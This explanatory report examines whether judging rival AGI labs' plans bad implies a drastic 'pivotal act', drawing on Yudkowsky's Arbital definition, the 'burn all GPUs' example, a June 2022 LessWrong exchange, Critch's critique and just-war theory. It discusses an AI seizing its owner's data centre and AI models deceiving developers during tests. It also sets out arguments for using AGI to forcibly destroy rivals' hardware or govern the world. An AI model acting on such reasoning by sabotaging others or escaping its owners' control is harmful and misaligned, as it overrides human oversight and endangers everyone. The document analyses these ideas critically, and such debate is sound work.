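# Does Judging Rival AGI Labs' Plans Bad Mean That a Drastic Pivotal Act Is Needed?

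## What is a pivotal act, and how did the question arise?

In writing about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, a pivotal act is an action large enough to take humanity out of danger, usually by preventing anyone from building an AI that would destroy the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the term in 2015. Arguments about whether anyone should plan such an act often start from the claim that the other companies building powerful AI have bad plans, so somebody will have to stop them. In June 2022 a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, asked whether that conclusion follows.

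Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and an AGI lab is an organisation trying to build it. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. People who expect AGI to cause a catastrophe usually doubt that it would stay near human level for long. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a short statement of their view, predicts that AGI capable of science and engineering would vastly outperform human intelligence immediately or very soon after it is built.

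Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, so that it does not cause a catastrophe. The pessimists would settle for much less than a machine with perfect values. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect AGI to be lethal, Yudkowsky (2022) wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI that did one huge and useful piece of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not think the field was on course to achieve even that.

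Judging a lab's plan bad means expecting that carrying it out would probably end in catastrophe, whatever the lab intends. A lab full of careful and well-meaning people can have a bad plan if its methods would fail on the first system powerful enough to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to try again. Yudkowsky also thought some labs were careless. In 2022 he complained that the people leading Facebook AI Research, among others, openly disdained talk of AGI safety. But his argument does not depend on that complaint, and he would have judged most plans bad even at labs that showed no such disdain.

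### The definition and why Yudkowsky guarded it

Yudkowsky explained the term on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. His article *Pivotal act* defines it as an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The long timescale is meant to exclude most good deeds and most disasters, which make no difference after a billion years unless they affect how humanity comes through the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The article also gives a definition that is easier to apply, in which a pivotal act upsets the gameboard, either by settling a win or by making one drastically more likely.

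Arbital illustrates this with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red ones good and black ones fatal, and the many other cards are lesser AI products such as chess programs and voice assistants. Researchers keep dealing until an ace turns up. A card that slows the dealing by 1% does not matter on this scale. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. Arbital doesn't specify how large an improvement between those two must be to count, so the term has clear cases but a rather vague boundary.

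Yudkowsky called the term "guarded", by which he meant that he was asking people not to stretch it, and he had a particular temptation in mind. Suppose a funder worried about human extinction offers grants for AI safety. A researcher who would sooner write about truck drivers losing their jobs to robots can argue that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries are more likely to race each other to build AI. Every step might be true. But truckers' jobs are one influence among a great many on world growth, and the same goes for growth and hostility, so very little of the effect survives to the end of the chain. Arbital treats mathematics the same way. An AI confined so tightly that it can only prove theorems chosen in advance would advance mathematics, and mathematics is useful for alignment research, yet the world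 would be in as much danger as before. (If someone thought of a spectacular use for such a machine, the page adds, MIRI would change its mind.)

Arbital's definition of a pivotal act depends on the size of an event's effect, not the means, so diplomacy can qualify. If a series of conversations led every lab to stop for good, those conversations would upset the gameboard as thoroughly as any machine could. Readers will tend to overlook this because Arbital warns against counting additions to general goodness, such as friendlier relations between nations, as pivotal. That warning makes it fair to call goodwill in general "helpful, not pivotal", but it doesn't rule out diplomacy with a large enough effect.

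### Pivotal does not mean violent

Two of Arbital's own examples of potential pivotal acts also don't require anybody to attack a rival. One is human intelligence enhancement, provided that the best enhanced people become significantly smarter than the smartest unenhanced people. The other is uploading, which means copying human minds into computers. In the worked example, an AI uploads fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, so they can do about 27 years of work in one day. They might still fail to solve alignment, but the act counts because they would no longer be racing everyone else at equal speed and would have time to check their work.

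Curing cancer is not a pivotal act, because it would leave the alignment problem where it was. Arbital's other examples of acts that don't count are proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and making a billion dollars on the stock market. Its borderline cases are a widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120, and a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies. The world government is at least borderline even though it is a political arrangement with no exotic technology.

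Only one entry on the list of potential pivotal acts is directly about stopping other people. In that entry, an AI built for limited tasks could prevent the origin of all hostile superintelligences. Arbital adds that in the nice case the prevention would be temporary and would do only an acceptable amount of collateral damage, which implies that there are worse cases. Because this entry raises the possibility of force, this report uses *drastic act* for a pivotal act that stops other projects by force, sabotage or threat, without their consent. Other pivotal acts, such as enhancement and uploading, are not drastic.

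Violence doesn't make an act pivotal either. A LessWrong commenter wrote in 2021 that, under Arbital's definition, dropping nuclear weapons on every chip factory on Earth would seem to be a borderline case at most. People could rebuild the factories, and a six-year delay makes a large difference a billion years later only if somebody has a second plan for using those years to achieve lasting safety. Yudkowsky applied a similar standard to machines that would melt the world's large stocks of AI chips. He said this would count as pivotal if it also prevented anyone from building new ones, so that AGI development stayed suspended until someone chose to unlock it.

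### How the meaning narrowed

At first "pivotal" covered bad events as well as good ones, including an AI taking over the universe and wiping out everything of value. Someone who asked how hard pivotal acts tend to be would therefore get very different answers depending on whether destroying the world counted, because destroying it looks much easier than saving it. On 16 November 2021 a LessWrong commenter, with Yudkowsky's agreement, rewrote the Arbital page to reserve "pivotal act" for good events. The page now called bad ones "existential catastrophes" and used "astronomically significant events" for both. The day before, according to LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* index, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo had published a long discussion of how hard alignment is, one of a series that brought the term into much wider use.

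The term's meaning narrowed a second time without anybody deciding that it should. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky himself describes a pivotal act as something that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world, which is only one entry on the Arbital list. Andrew Critch, a researcher who opposes planning for pivotal acts, stays closer to the older sense in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, where he defines the term as a single, large, world-changing act that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. By November 2023 the popular meaning had become narrower and darker, and Mayer (2023) complained in *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are* that many people equated the term with a dystopian scheme to deploy AGI and take over the world.

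Others complained that the term was getting looser. On 7 June 2022 a LessWrong user called Raemon asked people to keep to the strict definition, because he kept meeting people who used "pivotal act" for anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades. Both popular senses, the loose one and the dark one, are about what happens to rival projects. People had mostly stopped discussing enhancement and uploading, which partly explains why a reader in 2022 could immediately take "pivotal act" to mean an attack.

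One commenter told Raemon that the term did harm even when people used it correctly, because it drew an artificial line through a continuous range of actions and encouraged people to dream up heroic deeds. The reply was that anyone who dislikes the concept should stop using it rather than water it down, since it helps people ask how exactly a plan would end the period of danger. I think both have a point, though the first complaint is partly about the word and the reply is about the question behind it.

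### "Burn all GPUs"

The best-known example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", which Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* is the example he usually gives, though he does not endorse it. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips on which labs train and run most large AI models. In this example, an AGI would design nanomachines, which are robots on the scale of molecules, and send them out to destroy the chips wherever they were.

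He adds that he does not advocate this. It would be a poor choice even for someone with a powerful AGI, because the nanomachines would have to operate across the whole messy surface of the Earth, and making them do so safely would be needlessly hard. All the pivotal acts he knows of lie outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can discuss in public without scandal, so any example would provoke outrage. He chose this one partly because he can truthfully answer that he would never do it. He calls the example "a mild overestimate" of the power an AI would need to prevent somebody else from destroying the world within six months or three years.

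Yudkowsky also uses this example to test proposed alignment methods, asking how one could use them to align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He says many proposals fail this test because either the system they describe is too weak for the job, or a system strong enough would not be easy to align.

Yudkowsky says "burn all GPUs" is not his actual plan, but he still claims that stopping the other builders takes something nearly as powerful. So it is a mistake to quote the example as his plan, and too generous to treat it as only a figure of speech. A reader can fully accept the disclaimer and still conclude that the real plan, whatever it is, must be about as drastic.

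### The exchange of June 2022

Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* on LessWrong on 5 June 2022. The text is long and often scornful, and some readers had questions they did not dare to ask under it. One of them started the *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread*, explaining that they disliked conflict, found Yudkowsky intimidating and did not want to look uninformed. Under the thread's rules, people were to ask without doing any homework first, and questions of the form "but why can't we just do ABC?" were especially welcome.

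The relevant exchange began when a commenter quoted the seventh item of *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky claims that no weak pivotal act exists, meaning that no AI is both weak enough to be safe without alignment and strong enough to prevent every other AGI from destroying the world a year later. The commenter questioned whether anyone could be that confident, since it is generally hard to prove a negative.

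A second commenter agreed that negatives are hard to prove but offered an argument they found suggestive. The rival labs are following plans that people worried about catastrophe consider bad, so any pivotal act must be able to stop those plans. If we are an AGI lab with our own plan, an AI that can disrupt the other labs' plans can presumably disrupt ours too, and it could start by taking full control of the computers in our data centre. The commenter granted that this does not lead directly to the end of the world, but argued that an AI with such abilities is hardly weak, so its safety could not rest on weakness.

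In this argument, the claim that the other labs' plans are bad is only a step toward a conclusion about how dangerous one's own AI would have to be. The second commenter did not recommend attacking anyone or say how the disruption would happen.

A third commenter questioned that step, asking whether the other labs' plans being bad really means that the world needs something as drastic and violent-seeming as burning all the GPUs with nanobots. The commenter knew that Yudkowsky had tried to settle the matter in the fourth item of his list, where he says that humanity cannot simply decide not to build AGI, but was not satisfied. The commenter thought the necessary pivotal acts would probably be much more boring and much less technological, such as conversations with a few important people, probably the leaders of the top AI labs. Arbital's definition allows this use of "pivotal act", even if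 most people on the forum had stopped using the term that way.

The commenter had heard that people had already tried this without success, but did not know how thoroughly they had tried, and suspected that people who had attended such meetings were not free to discuss them. The commenter still thought there should be hundreds of approaches to different influential people, including pleas, compromises and bargains, before anyone concluded that the logical course was "nanobots". Another user replied with a list of obstacles to any such agreement, starting with the size of the expected benefits of AI and the number of competitors who would have to give them up.

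## Does the conclusion follow from the premise?

The LessWrong commenter who balked at nanobots was questioning an inference, and the inference is easier to judge once somebody writes it out. In its barest form it runs:

1. If a lab builds AGI by following a bad plan, the result will probably be a catastrophe.
2. The rival labs' plans are bad.
3. Therefore someone must carry out a drastic act to stop them.

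As it stands, the argument is invalid. An argument is valid only if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so one imaginable counterexample, however unlikely, is enough to show that it is invalid. Suppose there are three rival labs, all with plans that would probably kill everyone. Engineers at the first catch their newest model lying to them, get scared and drop the project. The second stops because a legislature bans what it is doing. The third spends all its money on a method that never produces AGI. Both premises are true in this case, and nobody has sabotaged anything.

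Calling a lab's plan bad means that it would go badly if carried out, not that the lab will carry it out. A friend's plan to drive home drunk is terrible, but it doesn't follow that somebody has to slash his tyres, because he might hand over the keys or fall asleep on the sofa.

People who make the argument seriously are usually leaning on other beliefs, which seem to them too obvious to mention.

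### The missing premises

To get from bad plans to a drastic act, the argument needs at least six more premises:

- The rival labs will carry out their plans unless someone stops them.
- Stopping the labs that people can name today isn't enough, and someone must stop everyone capable of building AGI.
- The stop must last.
- No softer means would achieve this in time.
- A drastic act is feasible.
- The drastic act would not cause something as bad as the catastrophe it prevented.

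The claim that the labs will press on is a forecast about companies and the people who run them. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, pointed out that an AI likely to destroy the world is worthless to its makers, so they have no deep economic incentive to build it. They might still build it by mistake, or because they think the odds are better than the pessimists do. The premise therefore depends on the labs remaining wrong, or willing to gamble, until they build such an AI.

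The premise about everyone capable comes from Yudkowsky, who expects in *AGI Ruin* that five more actors will be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. If he is right, talking to three chief executives won't stop a company that somebody founds next year. But a drastic act would also be harder, because it would have to reach all the same people. And stopping people doesn't always require force. In a comment on Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), an essay against planning such acts, one reader imagined a contract in which every lab promises to halt its work if the builders of the first AGI ask it to. Force would then be needed only against the few who refused to sign or broke their promise.

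How long the stop must last depends on what people would do with the time. Grace suspects that people have a bad habit of treating a delay that cannot be permanent as no delay at all, though she adds that this may be unfair to them. Ten years would help alignment researchers a good deal if they had some idea how to use the time, but very little if they were stuck.

Supporters of drastic acts also have to explain how the effects would last. A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* asked what a team that had melted the world's GPUs would do next. The commenter argued that every government would regard the team as an enemy, and countries would rebuild the chip factories in a more hostile mood. To prevent that, the team would need an AI able to defeat every army on Earth, and would then probably have to govern the world or persuade existing governments to cooperate. The commenter doubted that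 this was any easier than convincing governments in the first place.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who defended the unilateral approach in the same discussion, accepted the point about rebuilding. He suggested AI-driven propaganda, or nanomachines that destroy GPUs and are very hard to eradicate, though he said these weren't realistic proposals. The commenter replied that propaganda on that scale would amount to an AI-powered world government, and that people would find ways around the nanomachines' definition of a GPU. The commenter's argument was stronger, at least on chip-burning. A stop that lasts for years has to survive what governments do in those years, so a drastic act would not avoid the politics it was supposed to bypass.

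The premise about softer means carries the most weight, and it is a negative claim about a very long list. Grace's examples of softer ways to slow AI down include:

- talking researchers, funders and chip makers out of the work
- paying them to stop, or shaming them in public
- getting labs to agree in advance on when they would pause
- restricting the supply of computing power
- changing what journals publish

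Even if each of the softer means would fail alone, several might work together. There are also other options besides softer means and drastic acts. For example, a government can close a lab under an ordinary law without the lab's consent, which is very different from sabotage by a competitor. The conclusion follows only if ordinary law and peaceful pivotal acts, such as enhancement and uploading, would fail too.

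Another option is to leave the rivals alone and protect people from what they build. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* asked why a lab with safe AGI could not use it to deploy vaccines against new viruses, deter attackers and help other projects strike bargains. The commenter later acknowledged that safety work takes time and money, so less cautious projects might overtake the safe one.

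Even a necessary act may be impossible, just as a patient may need a drug that nobody has invented. A pessimist who shares Yudkowsky's doubts about alignment can accept every premise on the list except feasibility and conclude only that humanity is in terrible trouble.

Philosophers of war have worked on something like the last two premises. One traditional condition for a just war is that it has some hope of success. Thomas Hurka, in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008), treats this as part of the condition that a war must be proportionate, because a war with little or no chance of achieving its aims is too destructive for its expected benefits. If the same reasoning applies to drastic acts, we have to estimate whether an act would work before we can judge whether its harm is acceptable, and a lower chance of success justifies less harm in attempting it.

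Most of the six premises are empirical, so evidence about companies, governments and technology could in principle settle them, although some of it might arrive too late to be useful. The premise about harm is partly empirical, but "as bad" also requires a value judgment. Two people could agree that a drastic act would probably prevent extinction and leave a lasting dictatorship, and still disagree about whether anyone should carry it out. Hurka gives more weight to the harms an act directly causes than to its benefits. Anyone who shares that view will refuse some acts that a person who simply added up the gains and losses would perform.

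### What "required" could mean

The need for a drastic act doesn't follow by logic alone from the rivals' plans being bad, as the world with the three failed labs shows. People who say that the bad plans require such an act might mean that it does.

They might instead mean that humanity will not survive without a drastic act. This is practical necessity, in the sense that water is necessary in a desert. The premises about the labs pressing on, everyone capable of building AGI, duration and softer means all support this claim. Feasibility and harm don't affect it, because something can be necessary and also impossible or monstrous.

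Or they might mean that a drastic act is the best option in expectation, that is, when each possible outcome is weighted by its probability. That claim depends on how feasible and how harmful the act would be, but it could be true even if softer means might work.

People discussing AI switch between the last two meanings without noticing, partly because practical necessity is harder to define than it looks. Seth Lazar, in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012), begins with the ordinary idea that harming an attacker is necessary if the defender cannot avert the threat without doing so. He then imagines a defender who can shoot the attacker dead, with a 0.9 chance of saving his own life, or disarm her and break one of her ribs, with a 0.5 chance. Under the ordinary idea, he must try to disarm her because doing so *can* avert the threat, and this would hold even if the chance were 0.1 or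 lower. Lazar rejects this because it amounts to ignoring the defender's interests. One repair he considers is to call the greater harm necessary when no less harmful option would give the defender an equal or better chance, provided the harm is still proportionate to the threat.

Lazar's case helps the pessimists up to a point. The mere possibility that persuading lab leaders would work doesn't make a drastic act unnecessary in any sense that matters. But a pessimist who argues this way is now comparing odds rather than claiming that nothing else could work, and so has to give odds for the drastic act as well.

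The claim that a drastic act is practically necessary differs from the claim that it is the best option. The first means that humanity has almost no chance of surviving by softer means, and the second means that the drastic act improves the chance of survival by enough to outweigh its extra harm. Suppose softer means give humanity a 2% chance of survival and a drastic act gives it 1%. Softer means are then nearly hopeless, but the drastic act is still the worse option. If the chances were 30% and 60%, the drastic act would not be necessary, since humanity might well survive without it, but it could be the better option, depending on how much harm it did.

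Another of Lazar's examples bears on the commenter's complaint that people had not tried hard enough. A defender shoots an attacker dead, unaware that a hidden button under his desk would have raised an impenetrable barrier between them. Given all the facts, the shooting was unnecessary. Lazar thinks the more useful standard is the evidence available to a reasonable person in the defender's position, and by that standard it was necessary. An agreement between labs that nobody has yet thought of could be like that button. But someone who never looked for softer means can't claim, as Lazar's defender can, that they could not have been expected to know of one.

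The commenter's demand for hundreds of attempts at agreement first is close to the rule of last resort in just war theory. Eamon Aloyo writes in *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort* (2015) that many people take the rule to permit war only after peaceful options with a reasonable chance of success have had a reasonable time to work and have failed. Aloyo argues for abandoning the rule because following it can mean causing or allowing severe harm. The pessimists could argue similarly about AI, since somebody might finish building AGI during any year spent on talks. Still, the usual rule already requires only options with a reasonable chance, tried for a reasonable time, so it doesn't oblige anyone to work through all of the commenter's hundreds of approaches while the danger grows.

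It is also possible to try persuasion first and keep a pivotal act as a back-up. One reader of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* sketched a research group that would develop safe AGI, try to convince governments to act, and shut down everyone else's research only if governments did nothing and AGI projects kept multiplying. Another reader replied that such a group would constantly calculate when to switch to the back-up, and might switch so early that the back-up became the whole plan.

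### From "someone must" to "we must"

Even if every premise on the list were true, the argument would show only that someone should carry out a drastic act, not who should do it. People who work at a lab, or advise one, can easily assume that it should be their lab.

Grace complains about this use of "we". She writes that when people discuss what "we" can do about AI, they usually mean the AI safety community, the United States, or themselves and their readers. Other people may have good options even if those groups have none. If the United States would like to restrict AI but holds back because it fears China would race ahead, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down, and somebody could point this out to people in China.

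Critch makes the same distinction with a harder example. He would like humanity to develop ways of destroying computer hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet, but he opposes having AGI labs plan to build them. So he can accept that somebody should have the power to shut a project down by force and still deny that a lab should have it.

Another problem with "we" is that every lab can use the argument. If Lab A and Lab B each think the other's plan is bad, each can conclude by the same reasoning that it must shut the other down, and both may be right about the other's plan. A lab therefore needs another premise to conclude "we must", namely that its own plan is good enough to keep its AI under control during the act. Its low opinion of other labs' plans is no evidence for that. The argument that started the June 2022 exchange had already come close to this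 point by including the concern that an AI might disrupt its owner's plans.

One commenter on Critch's essay agreed that founding a company in order to commit a pivotal act was not necessarily a good idea, but proposed a more modest rule, that good people who happened to have an AI capable of one should take the opportunity. The commenter argued that bad people would do so whatever the norm was. The commenter also worried that a team might act before it was sure of its own AI, and thought ordinary cost-benefit calculation should handle that risk. A team that has just built such a powerful AI and believes its rivals are close behind may find that calculation hard to do well. Another participant said only that who should act "depends on the situation", and that if the world had better odds of enforcing a halt than the lab did, the world should do it.

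### Fallacy or pessimism?

Critch published his essay in April 2022, two months before the exchange on LessWrong. By then he had heard a version of the argument from dozens of people, and he set it out in three steps:

1. AGI is a dangerous technology that could cause human extinction unless people align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to develop AGI makes it safe but allows other projects to continue, one of those projects will probably develop an unsafe AGI in the end and cause human extinction.
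3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to build weapons that destroy the other groups' hardware, for example nanotechnology aimed at GPUs or drones carrying small electromagnetic charges.

This version includes some of the premises that the short argument leaves out. The group in Critch's example has an AGI that it believes it can safely instruct, which supplies much of the premise that a pivotal act is feasible. The claim that one of the surviving projects will end in disaster implies that rivals will continue and that stopping only some of them would not be enough.

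Critch accepts both premises, though he would rather say that "the world", not the first group, allows the other projects to continue. He denies that the conclusion follows, because a group that has AGI does not have to use it to shut down the others. Long before that point, he argues, the group will probably have developed other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential and neutral outsiders who had not believed them possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. He thinks people who make the argument fallaciously assume that the technologists will have to do everything themselves.

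Some of Critch's readers may have doubted that anyone really held this view. He answered that much of the talk was ambiguous joking, but that he had met at least a dozen people who meant it. By his account, they thought that AGI labs should shut down other AGI labs because AGI labs are bad, and should do it by force "because otherwise it won't get done". That last clause is roughly the missing premise about softer means. They stated it, but they seem to have given him little reason to believe it.

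A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version argued that supporters of pivotal acts were not committing the fallacy Critch described, but were "just much more pessimistic" about gathering evidence and convincing global institutions to act. The commenter said that nearly everyone who talks about pivotal acts pictures a world like the present one, in which most organisations don't share their fears, and that telling them the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they can't get the United Nations to care. The commenter agreed with Critch about the downsides of advocating aggressive unilateral action, but wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another reader thought that many supporters of pivotal acts would admit their strategy was unlikely to succeed, but believed that regulation was even less likely to.

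Wentworth supported the pessimism with the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. He said the world had not banned it, despite plenty of ideas for regulating it and plenty of frightening demonstrations. He thought AI would be even harder to ban, because plagues are easy to understand and gain-of-function research has no giant economic incentive behind it. About a year later, he said he should probably lose some credit for this forecast because governments had moved marginally closer to stopping work on more capable AI, although he still didn't expect a ban.

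The reply is largely right. "Fallacy" is a fair word for people who never considered outside help, but not for those who considered it and gave up on it. Critch reports that most of the serious advocates he met seemed not to have thought about it. Those who gave up on it disagree with Critch about how governments and other outsiders would respond to evidence of danger, and Wentworth's partial retreat shows that events can shift opinions on this. Critch depends on a forecast as much as they do. He wrote that there were many viable options for regulating AI, a claim one reader challenged by asking him to name three.

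But pessimism about institutions supplies only one of the missing premises. It gives no reason to think that a drastic act would work, or that its effects would last. Wentworth saw that the question was comparative, and said that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how other people would react to the plan. He offered no calculation to support such a large claim. Another participant, who shared much of his pessimism about regulation, felt that something was off about the way people treated "everyone else's ideas seeming more impossible than mine own".

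Some of the dispute would also remain even if everyone agreed on all the forecasts. Wentworth wrote that an opponent of unilateral acts could argue either that they would not reduce the risk of extinction much more than a joint effort would, which is an empirical claim, or that they would be so bad that people should accept a much higher risk of extinction to avoid them. Critch's main complaint, that merely intending such an act makes other labs more frightened and reckless, is also empirical. Few people seem willing to defend the second argument outright, but it is logically consistent.

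Rob Bensinger of MIRI thinks that a pivotal act will very likely be necessary. Replying to Critch in June 2022, he objected to making the subject taboo and said that people should spend years discussing such acts openly instead of rushing into one at the last minute. But he also warned AGI projects not to destroy the world themselves, or "commit the fallacy of 'something must be done, and this is something!'" He preferred an act less drastic than burning GPUs, a version of uploading in which the copied thinkers would keep track of AGI projects around the world and intervene in a more targeted way, without destroying property on a massive scale.

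## Why do some people think that nothing milder would work?

Critch's pessimistic readers predicted that milder measures would fail, but they gave few reasons beyond governments' poor record. The best-known reasons, in points 4 to 7 of *AGI Ruin*, are more about technology than politics. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who badly wanted to cooperate would run out of time.

### More builders every year

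Point 4 starts from the spread of hardware and knowledge. GPUs are everywhere, and researchers keep improving the algorithms and publishing the results, so each year the same level of ability takes less computing power. At first only the leading lab can build an AGI able to destroy the world, then a few large companies can, and eventually fairly weak organisations can too. Yudkowsky therefore forecasts that five more actors would follow the first within two years.

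He had described the process in more detail in a September 2021 online chat, published in edited form as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He pictured DeepMind building AGI first and holding back, with another company following a year later. If that company was Anthropic, it might hold back too. But after two years the technology would start to reach Facebook AI Research, home hobbyists, and intelligence agencies stealing code from each other. In one scenario, the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services all steal a copy. China and Russia sensibly decide not to run it, but France gives it to three French corporations, and everybody dies.

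The number of builders matters so much because every one of them has to hold back. Suppose each builder has a 90% chance of holding back for a year, and each decides independently. The chance that all of them hold back is about 73% with three builders, 53% with six and 12% with twenty. These figures are only an illustration, and they depend heavily on the assumption of independence. Builders who have signed the same treaty, or seen the same frightening accident, don't decide independently, and an agreement is meant to tie their decisions together. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if each new builder decides independently of the others.

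In a preface to the transcript, he writes that at least some of the top people, at DeepMind and Anthropic for example, would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world. But he is pessimistic about what happens once the technology spreads beyond such labs. He still advises anyone who would rather cooperate to do so, since a world that ends a year later is better than one that ends immediately.

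### Yudkowsky's own exception

In point 4, Yudkowsky writes that if all the powerful actors held back together, this would only delay the deadline, unless progress in both computer hardware and software came to "complete severe halts" across the whole Earth. People often leave out this exception when they repeat the point.

Progress in both chips and algorithms would have to stop, because either can make up for the other. If chips stopped improving but researchers kept finding better algorithms, existing chips would eventually be enough for AGI. If algorithms stopped improving, cheaper chips would let more people run the existing ones.

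States could bring about a worldwide halt by treaty and ordinary law, without using an AGI or sabotaging a rival, though they might have to threaten a country that refused to join. Point 4 therefore doesn't show that only a drastic act could prevent the catastrophe. If Yudkowsky is right about the technology, though, an agreement would have to cover the whole planet, and research as well as hardware.

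Yudkowsky rejects a coordinated halt to AGI development on political grounds. In a 2021 chat, he called the difficulties technical, and someone objected that humanity's inability to agree not to build AGI sounded like a coordination problem. Yudkowsky answered that he had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in its computing industry and made powerful computers only in one hidden base, but that Earth "was never going to go down that route". He said that at any level of coordination he found remotely plausible, the problem was technical. Someone who finds more coordination plausible can accept everything he says about chips and algorithms and still disagree with his conclusion. *The Problem*, an essay with a similarly alarming view of AGI, calls on governments to halt development.

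### A safe AI that stops nobody

Point 5 is about building only weak, harmless systems. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a sponge, which is very safe but does not prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later. A careful lab that stuck to harmless products would do no damage itself, but it would leave the dangerous work to less careful labs.

From this, Yudkowsky concludes in point 6 that somebody must use a powerful AGI to stop the other builders, and must do so while only one or a few actors have AGI. In his view, the lab that tries will have a deadline and must get alignment right on the first attempt, because a serious failure would kill everyone. He thinks either constraint would be terribly dangerous on its own, even if a lab with a deadline had unlimited safe retries or a lab with a single attempt had unlimited time.

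The sponge argument works well against anyone who hopes to make the world safe just by being harmless, but less well against people who want to use harmless systems as part of a larger plan. An AI that helped inspectors find hidden data centres would not stop anyone by itself, but it might make possible an agreement that would.

### The argument against weak pivotal acts

In point 7 Yudkowsky defends his claim that no weak pivotal act exists. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

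1. Preventing every other AGI from coming into existence takes a great deal of power, because the other builders don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the lab trying to stop them.
2. If people could do this without a powerful AI, they could do it now.
3. They can't do it now, so the AI would have to work out how to do things that people can't.
4. An AI able to do that is not safe by virtue of being weak.

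A commenter in the June 2022 thread said that an AI weak enough to be safe can't do anything that a committed group of people couldn't do without it. Yudkowsky's example of an inadequate act is releasing GPT-4 on Twitter to give scientifically literate arguments about everything. He says that this would be cool but wouldn't stop Facebook AI Research, and that if something did stop Facebook, an eager group of open-source programmers might destroy the world a year later.

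The second and third steps are flawed because they use "could" and "can't" in two different senses. People may fail to do something because they don't know how, or because they haven't agreed to do it. Closing a chip factory doesn't require superhuman intelligence. Governments already have laws and inspectors but haven't decided to use them. The rivals also aren't on the same level as a large government, even if they are on the same level as another lab.

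A weak AI might also help bring that decision about, even without the power to stop anyone, if it deceived its developers during a test and they published the results. Yudkowsky considered public fear in 2021 and thought it would probably backfire. He could imagine opportunistic officials concluding that their own country must build AGI first so that the AGI would be good. He may be right, but this is a forecast about officials, and the four steps don't support it.

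The argument also treats strength as a single quantity. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky himself mentions AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which he says solved a famous problem though it is far below superintelligence. A program can therefore be far better than people at one valuable task and harmless in other respects. Yudkowsky answers in point 8 of *AGI Ruin* that the best algorithms for hard problems readily generalise to other problems, much as a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. This is more convincing for inventing nanomachines than for searching satellite photographs. Still, nobody has described a narrow program that would do the decisive part of the job, and Yudkowsky says people have looked for one.

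The exchange on LessWrong began with a related argument, that an AI able to defeat the rivals' defences could defeat its owner's too. This is hard to dispute if the AI chooses its own methods. The owner physically controls the machines and decides which tools the AI gets, but all the big labs try to protect their computers, and an AI that can break into a rival's data centre from outside is already running inside its owner's. A tool with no aims of its own is different, just as a missile doesn't threaten the people who launch it merely because it could destroy a building like theirs.

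The commenter's argument also works only if the AI has to overpower the rivals. An AI that helped negotiators find terms acceptable to every lab would disrupt all their plans without needing the ability to break into anything.

### What these dangers count against

If the argument about weak acts succeeds, it shows that using an AI to stop rivals by force is dangerous, which counts against the drastic option at least as much as against softer means. *AGI Ruin* compares an AGI carrying out a pivotal act to a nuclear core that melts down unless people actively maintain its design. A lab that deployed such a system against its rivals would risk the same catastrophe it wanted to prevent.

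By Yudkowsky's own account, the drastic act can't be done with current methods. When someone in the 2021 chat proposed that a few cooperating projects could build an aligned AGI and use it to stop everyone else, he replied that aligning a system strong enough to do this was too hard to manage in the two years before the world ended.

Points 4 and 5 count against anything short of a worldwide halt, while points 6 and 7 mostly show how difficult the alternative is. Together they make a better case for despair than for a drastic act. Readers who conclude that someone should destroy the GPUs have overlooked points 6 and 7.

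He also hints at a drastic option that would need no AI. In the same chat he says that even "a handful of major governments who aren't willing to start nuclear wars over things" could not prevent somebody else from building AGI. Governments willing to start nuclear wars might be able to prevent it, but he does not pursue the idea.

### Lowering the risk a little at a time

The main reply is that nobody has to end the danger with a single act. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made this reply in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), published the same month as *AGI Ruin*. He still thinks powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He also agrees that not building it is a difficult policy problem, because it needs a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clearer. In 2019 he gave humanity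 even odds of rising to a challenge like this, and the response to COVID lowered his confidence.

But he calls the notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided" and lists several ways aligned AI could make the world safer without one. It could speed up alignment research and give people convincing demonstrations of what unaligned AI would do. It could also use up "free energy", his term for the untaken resources and opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. If aligned AIs have already found the flaws in the world's software and taken the profitable openings in the economy, a later unaligned AI will find less to seize.

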